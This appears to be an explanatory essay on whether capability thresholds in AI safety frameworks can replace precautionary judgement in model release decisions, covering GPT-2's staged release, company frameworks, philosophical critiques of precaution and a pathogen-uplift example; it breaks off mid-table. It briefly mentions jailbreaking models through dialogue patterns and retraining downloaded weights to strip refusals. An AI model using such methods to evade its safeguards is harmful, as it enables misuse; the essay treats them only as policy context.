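# Can capability thresholds replace precaution in decisions to release AI models?

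## Background: how the release of an AI model came to depend on thresholds

After training an AI model, a company must decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form. Since 2023, many leading developers have tied that decision to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model must have stated safeguards before the company develops it further or releases it. Before then, developers had no such thresholds. A developer that held a model back because of misgivings was acting on some version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has established the harm scientifically. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

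### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed in. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it writes. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware can run the model. In *Better language models and their implications*, dated 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would withhold this version's weights, along with the training data and code. It published a technical paper and a model about one-twelfth the size.

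OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It did not estimate how likely these misuses were or how much damage they would do. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model from the published description, and that withholding it would therefore at best limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss publication norms.

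MIT Technology Review reported six months later that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI's announcement was much more tentative than the popular account, in which the company declared the model "too dangerous to release". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes those words to OpenAI, but they do not appear in the announcement.

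In May 2019 OpenAI turned the refusal into a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also had some evidence on persuasion from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, researchers at Cornell University, who had shown people news articles written with GPT-2. In one cohort, 72% judged the articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In the post releasing the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

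OpenAI released the full model in November. In another Cornell survey, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase since August as a reason to release the model. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had retrained GPT-2 models to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector also caught only about 95% of the full model's output, when the company had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or better. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

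No stated level of ability triggered the decision to withhold or the decision to release. In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, how strong the demand for beneficial uses was, and what outside experts advised. It attached no level to any of them and said that it remained uncertain about some. In the credibility studies, 72% of readers believed the text, which counted towards caution, while a gain of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale counted towards release. Because OpenAI had not named a figure in February, nobody outside the company could have said beforehand what result would stop the next stage, or held OpenAI to it.

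The absence of the feared harms does not settle whether the caution was worthwhile. The model may have been too weak to cause them, the delay may have helped, or anyone who wanted such a tool may already have been able to get one. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, judged in 2019 that staged release had done little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent.

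### What a release decision covers

GPT-2 also shows that a model can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, data and code are all public. Most release decisions are choices among limited access for selected users, a public service, and downloadable weights.

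With limited access or a public service, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. However many users there are, the developer can watch for suspicious activity, cap the number of requests, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the service down.

Developers lose control of a model once its weights can be downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes such releases as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a file down, which will deter casual users, but determined users can find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot force a correction on copies it no longer holds. Downloadable weights also have benefits. Researchers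 can study the model closely, poorer institutions can build on work they could never have afforded, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. OpenAI's stages were downloads of this sort, so it could have cancelled the next stage at any time but could not have withdrawn a model it had already released.

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Revoking access to the model prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. The weights can also leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore also has to protect its weights.

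### How safety frameworks arose

According to The Decoder, companies settled on testing a model, adding protections and then releasing it, and they rarely withheld one outright until Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Releasing progressively larger versions for download in stages did not become standard practice. Solaiman, however, found a trend towards closed and limited access after GPT-2, strongest among large companies. Both accounts can be true because a company could sell the use of a model to the public while keeping its weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Companies did this partly for safety and plainly also for commercial reasons.

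Testing AI models before release raised the question of which results should hold a model back. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, suggested that developers answer this question publicly and in advance. Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. To explain the need for it, Anthropic described an imaginary car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would have to test each new car for such powers and decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

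Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The policy arranged models in AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was the company's commitment to pause the scaling of models, or delay their deployment, whenever its safety procedures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic did not intend the policy to be final. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), lists nine versions of it, up to version 3.4 in 2026, in its index *Published company policies*.

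OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. A developer's published policy on severe risks is usually called a safety framework. Governments encouraged companies to publish them. Britain asked companies to do so before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025) lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

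METR finds capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Even so, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

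### Thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and uplift

"Threshold" has more than one meaning in these documents. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR reproduces, sets one for biology and chemistry called High. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches a higher threshold, Critical, if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards for a model at that level must be in place while it is still in development.

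A risk threshold limits how probable and how large a harm may be, whatever abilities lead to it. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of an unacceptable level of risk of cyberattacks or fraud from a release. The strictest risk threshold would be a number, such as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit figures, but Bengio and colleagues observe that AI safety frameworks typically do not. The reason is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. A developer can test whether a model explains a laboratory procedure correctly, but to turn the result into a probability of mass death, it would also have to know how many people want to cause such harm, how many would turn to the model for help, and what else might stop them.

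A compute threshold is cruder than either. It is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities, and it places additional duties on the developer. This number doesn't measure what the model can do, but it serves as a first filter because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model.

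To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, developers run evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether it has a given ability or tendency. They may give the model exam-like questions, ask experts to probe it for weaknesses, or compare people who work with the model to people who work without it. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials with novices, testing how well the model automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. The UK government wanted thresholds tied to observations so specific that different observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met them. But it doubted that any set of predefined tests could yet detect every identified risk reliably enough.

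The trials with novices measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task compared with the tools already available. Suppose that 5 novices in 100 can complete a procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 can complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points. The result depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in general use. A developer that compared its model with rival models on sale today might find that it added almost nothing, and would then describe the release as having low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk other available models already create. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-2 when it considered how easily others could replicate the model. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases in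 marginal risk can add up to a large one.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Some protect the weights against theft. Others limit misuse by blocking dangerous requests, monitoring conversations, or checking who users are. Their value depends on how the model is released, because a filter on the developer's servers does not protect copies that people download and run themselves. A model could therefore meet a framework's requirements when the developer hosts it but not when its weights are available for download.

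Together, these parts form a procedure that OpenAI lacked in 2019. The developer describes a route to severe harm, names the ability that would make it possible, tests for that ability, and applies the prescribed safeguards if the model has it. The procedure still involves precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Critics of the precautionary principle have long complained that it gives no way to tell which risks are serious or well-evidenced enough to justify control. Capability thresholds seem to meet this complaint, but whether they do depends on two questions. Does a threshold identify which risks justify control? If it does, can a developer then decide on a release without precautionary judgement?

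## The objection that precaution does not say which risks count

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. West German lawmakers developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in the 1970s while preparing legislation on air pollution. Its supporters wanted to avoid repeating past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof of a link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. Governments have since written the principle into treaties on the ozone layer, the North Sea and the climate, but they have never agreed on its content. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a briefing for the European Parliament, found no universally accepted definition. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) counts more than twenty definitions.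 Critics argue that even the best-known versions do not identify which risks justify control.

### Weak, strong and moderate versions

The most famous version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which commits states to a precautionary approach according to their capabilities. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak form of the principle, because it removes one excuse for inaction but creates no clear duty to act. A government that does nothing on the grounds that the measures would be unpopular has not broken the rule. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) credits this observation to Carl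 Cranor, who took part in the conference that produced a much stricter version.

The Science and Environmental Health Network organised that conference in Wisconsin in January 1998, and the 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who attended signed its *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the signatories did not mention cost. They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, which makes this a strong form of the principle. For example, a company that wants to sell a new chemical would have to show that it is safe.

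The signatories did not specify how convincing the company's proof must be. Kaivanto describes a "super-strong" version from 2002 that does set a standard. It prohibits a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires certainty, which is a higher standard than criminal courts use.

In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission tried to turn the idea into a procedure. Someone must first identify a possible harmful effect, and scientists must evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain but gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may be inconsistent with the European Community's chosen level of protection. Decision-makers may then act or do nothing. Any measures must be proportional to the chosen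 level of protection and consistent with measures already taken in similar cases. Decision-makers must also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, and revise the measures as the science improves. They must not aim for zero risk, although the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

The Commission's policy puts the burden of proof on producers only in some cases. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to show that a product was safe before they could sell it. In most other cases, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the policy, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. Authorities taking precautionary action may shift that burden to the producer, but only case by case.

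Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, class the Commission's version as moderate. Under a moderate version, the possibility of severe and irreversible harm is a reason for precaution but does not automatically require a particular measure. They add that a version can be strong or weak in several respects. A rule can be strict about who must prove safety and lenient about how serious the harm must be, or the other way round.

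### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed a common structure for all these versions. As Turner and Hartzell summarise it, every precautionary rule has three parts. The harm condition, which Manson called the damage condition, describes the possible harm that triggers the rule. The knowledge condition describes how good the evidence must be that the activity would cause this harm. The remedy is what someone must then do. A complete rule might require a manufacturer to withdraw a pesticide (remedy) if two independent studies find that it causes tumours in rats (knowledge condition) and people are exposed to it in amounts that could cause cancer (harm condition). Changing the three parts can produce any number of precautionary principles.

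Set out in this way, the three texts have different gaps.

| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty is enough | Cost-effective measures of no stated kind |
| SEHN, Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Incomplete knowledge of cause and effect is enough | Precautionary measures of no stated kind, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
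| European Commission, Communication | Effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, if proportional |

The knowledge conditions in the Rio and Wingspread texts allow regulators to act without full proof, but they do not set the minimum evidence that would justify action. They do not separate a rumour from a nearly conclusive study, since both fall short of full certainty. The European Commission did set a minimum by requiring a scientific evaluation and reasonable grounds for concern. It also allowed decision-makers to rely on a minority of scientists, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. But it gave no measure of when grounds become reasonable, so two officials with the same evaluation could disagree.

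The harm conditions also differ in how much they leave open. "Serious or irreversible" excludes minor and temporary damage, but it could cover the loss of one pond or of a whole fishery. The Wingspread signatories did not exclude any kind of harm. The Commission tied its condition to the level of protection that society chooses, and deliberately left governments to judge which risks are acceptable, which it called a political responsibility.

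Turner and Hartzell examined whether better drafting could fix the gaps in the principle, using the Wingspread text as their test case. They first asked what should count as a threat. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity is a threat. If some preliminary evidence is required, someone has to decide how much, and requiring more excludes more of the uncertain cases that people wanted the principle to cover.

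It is also unclear which remedy precaution requires. A "precautionary measure" could mean abandoning the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, or preparing to repair the damage afterwards. Someone who knows little about how an activity causes harm also knows little about which of these would work. There is also no obvious point at which to stop, because one can nearly always imagine a further precaution. Limiting the remedy to cost-effective measures, as governments did at Rio, avoids excessive precaution. But a regulator then needs to know the costs and effects of each measure, and people turned to precaution because they lacked such knowledge. Turner and Hartzell concluded that the principle probably owes its appeal to its vagueness. In their view, it rallies people who care about the environment and distrust cost-benefit analysis, but fails as a guide to particular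 decisions.

### How the objection works

Critics argue that the precautionary principle sets no minimum for the severity of the harm or the strength of the evidence, so nobody can exempt an activity by showing that the feared harm is small or speculative. Because almost any activity could conceivably do grave harm, anyone who applies the principle literally must restrict nearly everything, including the precautions themselves. To avoid this, a regulator has to set a minimum. The choice of which activities to restrict then depends on the regulator's judgement and very little on the principle.

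Manson illustrated the part about precautions with an objection from the philosophy of religion. Blaise Pascal had argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, however unlikely that seemed. His critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God might punish those who believe only to protect themselves. The mere possibility of disaster therefore supports both belief and unbelief. Manson applied the same reasoning to what he called the catastrophe principle, a version of the precautionary principle in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require action. It is always possible that the precaution itself will lead to a catastrophe in the long run, so the principle supports both taking the precaution and refusing it.

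Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). The version he attacked requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. But regulation carries such risks too. Banning a pesticide may protect people from poisoning but expose others to malaria, so the rule forbids both permitting the pesticide and banning it. Sunstein argued that the principle is therefore self-defeating, because it rules out every option, including the regulation it requires.

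Sunstein argued that weak versions are empty because everyone already accepts that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction, so a rule to that effect changes nobody's behaviour. Vague versions have a similar fault, since a rule that leaves its key terms open does not settle particular cases. A rule with no content cannot also rule out every option, so the charges of emptiness and self-defeat cannot both apply to the same version. The objection therefore has to be a dilemma, in which any version strong enough to require something is self-defeating and any version mild enough to avoid this is empty. A defender of precaution can answer it by finding one version that requires something without ruling out every option.

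Martin Peterson, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that the search would fail. He claimed to have proved that any serious formulation of the principle contradicts reasonable conditions of rational choice. Suppose that one policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster and otherwise brings large benefits, while a second has a smaller chance of the same disaster and brings modest benefits. Peterson assumed that a large enough reduction in the chance of disaster can exactly make up for a loss of ordinary benefits. There must then be some chance of disaster for the second policy, say 1 in 1,200, that makes the two policies equally good. But a precautionary decision-maker, as Peterson defined one, always prefers the policy with the smaller chance of disaster, and so must rank the second policy higher even though the two are equally good. More precise wording would not remove this contradiction,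 because it comes from giving safety absolute priority over other goods.

### Replies to each step

The claim that weak versions are empty is the easiest to test, because it is partly about history. There are many cases in which people cited uncertainty to delay controls on a product that later proved harmful, and such cases should be rare if everyone already acted without waiting for proof. Besides asbestos, Bourguignon cites leaded petrol, which remained in use from the 1920s to the 1990s and which researchers have since linked to brain damage in children. The philosopher Daniel Steel has also argued that a weak version limits which decision rules people can use, even if it does not tell them what to decide. On his account, it excludes any rule that would lead to inaction whenever the science is uncertain. A regulator could not, for example, insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs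 numerical probabilities when nobody has them. This gives the weak version some content, but the regulator must still choose among the decision rules it allows.

Other defenders of precaution deny that a harm need only be conceivable to justify it. David Resnik's proposal, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would require reasonable measures only against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a precedent, an analogy with a known case or a mechanism that fits established theory. A very improbable threat can still be plausible. This test excludes Manson's imaginary catastrophes, since no scientific argument supports the bare possibility that a pesticide ban will end civilisation. But scientists can disagree about whether an analogy is close enough, and Resnik's criteria do not rank these kinds of support.

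Regulators can also exclude negligible risks by setting a minimum probability, such as one in a million a year. This supplies the cut-off that critics find missing. But it works only if someone can estimate the probability, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases where that is difficult or impossible. The regulator must also decide what counts as one risk, because a thousand separate products that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster together have a chance of about one in a thousand.

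Stephen Gardiner's reply addresses severity and evidence together. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin can give absurd advice. Suppose that one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, because 6 is better than 5. It would do so even if good conditions were 99% likely, when the first option would yield about 7 on average and the second about 15. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls:

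- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Few activities meet all four conditions, so a regulator who follows Gardiner does not have to restrict everything. Precautions will rarely meet them either, as long as their worst outcomes are acceptable. But the conditions still have to be interpreted, and people disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable, which are realistic, and how much they would mind losing the gains. Gardiner expects the argument about climate change to be over whether the conditions hold. He regards this as progress, because the parties would then be disputing the facts and values of the case rather than the meaning of the principle.

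Sunstein's alternative requires a much more serious harm before precaution applies. He would permit special measures against catastrophic risks even when regulators cannot estimate the probability of the worst outcome, but he would also have them consider the costs and dangers of those measures. The best-known critic of the precautionary principle therefore accepts a version of it for a small class of harms. Regulators using his version would still have to decide which harms count as catastrophic and how much to spend on avoiding them.

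Nassim Taleb and his co-authors draw a sharper line by reserving precaution for risks of ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and from which there is no recovery. Human extinction is the extreme case. They argue that even a small chance of ruin becomes large with repeated exposure. If an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing ruin each time, a society that repeats it independently 1,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The benefits of earlier rounds cannot offset this risk, since ruin wipes them out as well. Harm that stays local, however terrible, is left to ordinary risk management. The ruin criterion is a good answer to the complaint that precaution has no cut-off for severity, but it is less helpful in settling how much evidence is needed to call a risk ruinous. Taleb and his co-authors put genetically modified crops in that class,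 and someone who accepts their arithmetic can still doubt that the crops belong there.

The charge of self-defeat also assumes that acting and not acting carry roughly equal risks. The economist Alan Randall disputes this, and the historical cases support him. The costs of removing lead from petrol, for example, were far smaller than the damage the lead did to children. Where the risks on both sides are serious, Steel requires precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must first be consistent, so the version of the principle that supports it must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly. Under the consistency test, if weak evidence of cancer is enough to ban a pesticide, then equally weak evidence that a ban would spread malaria is enough to reject the ban. The regulator must then raise the standard of evidence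 or find another measure. The test rules out demanding strong evidence for one danger while accepting weak evidence for another, but more than one standard of evidence may pass it, and the regulator then has to choose between them.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejects three of the premises in Peterson's proof. He finds its treatment of uncertainty too narrow and its definition of the principle inadequate. He also doubts its condition on trade-offs, because some losses may not be measurable on the same scale as ordinary benefits. Someone who believes that no amount of convenience could compensate for even a slightly higher chance of human extinction deliberately rejects that condition and has not made a logical mistake. But Peterson's proof shows that such a person cannot also treat every good as exchangeable for every other. Deciding which harms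 ordinary benefits cannot compensate for remains a moral judgement.

### The same dispute about AI

Bronwyn Howell applied the criticism to AI in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. She repeats the established charges that the principle lacks a sound logical foundation and could distort regulatory priorities, protect favoured industries and stifle innovation. She describes the EU's AI Act as a product of precautionary thinking because it sorts applications by anticipated risk and requires high-risk ones to pass testing and approval before sale. Drug regulation works similarly, with the burden of proof on the developer. Her main argument is that precautionary AI rules developed around older "big data" systems and do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama.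 She would prefer case-based rules for specific applications.

Writing separate rules for each application, such as one for medical chatbots and another for legal ones, would narrow a regulator's task by making the likely harms clearer. The regulator would still have to set cut-offs for each application by deciding how serious an error must be, and how good the evidence of it, before restricting the product.

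Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, answers the charge that precaution stifles innovation. Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which EU institutions should fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. In the United States, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wants AI policy to follow an innovation principle instead of precaution. Kaivanto argues that the two principles conflict only in their strong forms, which treat safety or innovation as something that no other benefit can outweigh. In their weak forms, both require a regulator to consider the harm done by two possible mistakes, which are blocking a technology that would have been harmless and allowing one that turns out to be dangerous.

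Kaivanto compares these costs in a mathematical model from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on unreliable signals. The regulator weights each cost by its likelihood, then divides the expected cost of wrongly blocking the technology by the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should intervene if this ratio is low enough, let the technology spread if it is high enough, and wait and monitor if it falls in between. The width of this middle band depends on how well the available science can distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. If it cannot distinguish them at all, the band disappears and the decision depends only on whether the ratio is below or above one.

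### A model that might help a novice make a pathogen

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that correctly answers most questions about virology laboratory methods. The company has not yet run a trial with novices, and the experts it consulted disagree about whether written advice would let a beginner complete the practical steps. The company could offer the model without restrictions, host it with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, or not release it.

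Under the Rio wording, extended from the environment to public health, the company could not cite the lack of proof of danger as a reason to refuse a cost-effective filter, but it could still refuse because customers dislike filters. Under the Wingspread wording, the company must take precautions and carry the burden of proof. But a virology textbook also poses some threat to health, and the wording gives no reason to treat it differently. Under the Commission's procedure, the company would obtain a scientific evaluation and then ask whether the result gave reasonable grounds for concern, which is the question the experts disagreed about. The critics are therefore right that none of the three texts settles this release.

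The claim that precaution defeats itself is weaker here. Withholding the model could also cost lives, for instance if it would have helped researchers develop a vaccine. Under Manson's catastrophe principle, that possibility would count as much as the danger of an attack, so the company could neither release the model nor withhold it. Hosting the model with a filter avoids this problem, because the filter would block the riskiest requests while most medical research could continue. This option might also pass Steel's test of consistency, unless there were equally good evidence that the filter would do comparable harm, perhaps by obstructing work on an outbreak.

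The restricted versions lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Gardiner's requirement that probabilities be unreliable is clearly met, and an epidemic is an unacceptable outcome, but experts dispute whether this release could realistically lead to one. The condition about gains is easier to satisfy for the filter than for withholding the model, because the filter sacrifices little and withholding sacrifices all the model's benefits. Under Taleb's criterion, the company would have to determine whether the pathogen could spread without limit and cause irrecoverable harm. An attack that killed several thousand people before the pathogen died out would not qualify, although Anthropic's 2023 policy counted thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. A rule that excludes negligible risks would require an estimate of how likely the model is to enable an attack, and nobody has one.

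Howell's case-based approach is hard to apply to this example because the company is offering a general assistant, not an application for making pathogens, and the dangerous use would be a private conversation with it. Regulators could still control the sale of synthetic DNA, for example, and that might be a better safeguard than any restriction on the model. But the company would still need a way to decide what to do about a release planned for next month.

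Kaivanto's comparison of costs does give the company a method, but the result can depend on the estimated chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that wrongly withholding a harmless model would cost $1 billion in lost benefits, that releasing a dangerous one would cause $500 billion of damage, and that the evidence is so thin that only the ratio of the two expected costs matters. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is $0.99 billion for wrongly withholding it and $5 billion for wrongly releasing it. The ratio is about 0.2, so the company should withhold the model. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected costs are about $1 billion and $0.5 billion. The ratio is then about 2, so the company should release it. Experts who cannot agree on whether a novice would succeed are unlikely to agree on whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

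The disagreement matters much less for the filter. Suppose the filter would cost $50 million in lost business and inconvenience if the model were harmless, and would prevent half the damage if the model were dangerous. At a 0.1% chance of danger, the expected cost of filtering needlessly is about $50 million, while the expected cost of failing to filter is $250 million. The filter remains worthwhile until the chance of danger falls below about 1 in 5,000. People with very different views of the danger can therefore agree on a cheap precaution, and a weak precautionary rule can guide the decision without an exact cut-off. The vagueness objection is strongest when the precaution is expensive, such as giving up a release altogether.

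Kaivanto also suggests a regulatory sandbox, a trial that limits how many people use a technology and for how long, while a regulator watches the results. In the pathogen case, the company would give access to a small group of vetted testers and run the missing trial with novices before any wider release. A mistaken approval would do little harm during the sandbox, and the evidence would improve. The company would still have to decide beforehand which result should stop the release, as it would with a capability threshold. It would also have to keep the weights on its own servers during the sandbox.

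## What a capability threshold specifies and what it leaves open

The company in the pathogen example had to decide while experts were still arguing about what a beginner could do with its model. With a capability threshold, part of that argument takes place earlier. Before it has such a model, the developer names the ability that would worry it and promises what it will do if a model has it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, calls this promise an if-then commitment. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, he works through the example of a model that can guide a novice in making a weapon of mass destruction.

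### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky starts from the event he wants to prevent, a chemical or biological attack by people who could not have made the weapon without help. He supposes that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to produce and use such weapons. This hypothesis assumes that a lack of expert advice holds many would-be attackers back. If they mostly lack materials or practical skill instead, a model that gives excellent advice will enable few of them, and a threshold based on advice will do little to prevent attacks.

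The next part is the ability that would make the event possible, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model reaches it when its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Interaction matters because a model, unlike a manual, can suggest why a step failed. The tripwire also depends on what the user achieves, so a model could do very well on a biology exam without reaching it.

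The developer then needs a test. It cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it has to use stand-ins, such as harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills, and judge how well success at them predicts success at the real task. Karnofsky claims only that the commitment would reduce the risk if developers implemented it well and kept to it, and implementing it well depends largely on the choice of test.

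Once a model has the ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain them. Karnofsky admitted that developers might not meet the first of these requirements in time. In 2024, people could still "jailbreak" models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules. Nobody knew how to prevent this reliably without making the models refuse nearly everything.

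A developer that cannot provide the safeguards must delay. In Karnofsky's version, it should not deploy or even store the model until it can provide them. A company can hardly finish training a model it is not allowed to keep, so he expects the commitment to mean pausing development once there are warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire. The commitment also rules out releasing such a model's weights for download, because that would make them available to everyone, including terrorists.

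One way to avoid these costs without breaking the promise is to make the model worse at the dangerous task. Karnofsky mentions this option but notes that it has its own difficulties. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have since released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. A weakened model may stay below the threshold, but if its weights are public, the developer also has to consider whether users could restore the ability by retraining it.

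If a model lacks the ability, its developer bears none of these burdens except the cost of the test. Under the Wingspread wording, a developer would have to take precautions with every model that posed any threat to health, whereas under Karnofsky's commitment it can release a weak model without restrictions and keep the expensive measures for a strong one.

### The wording of six thresholds

Companies' own thresholds are terser than Karnofsky's. The table lists triggers from four developers, including both of OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity and both of Anthropic's for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The one in the table covers chemical, biological,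 radiological and nuclear weapons and comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it | Words that need interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | "bottlenecks", "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
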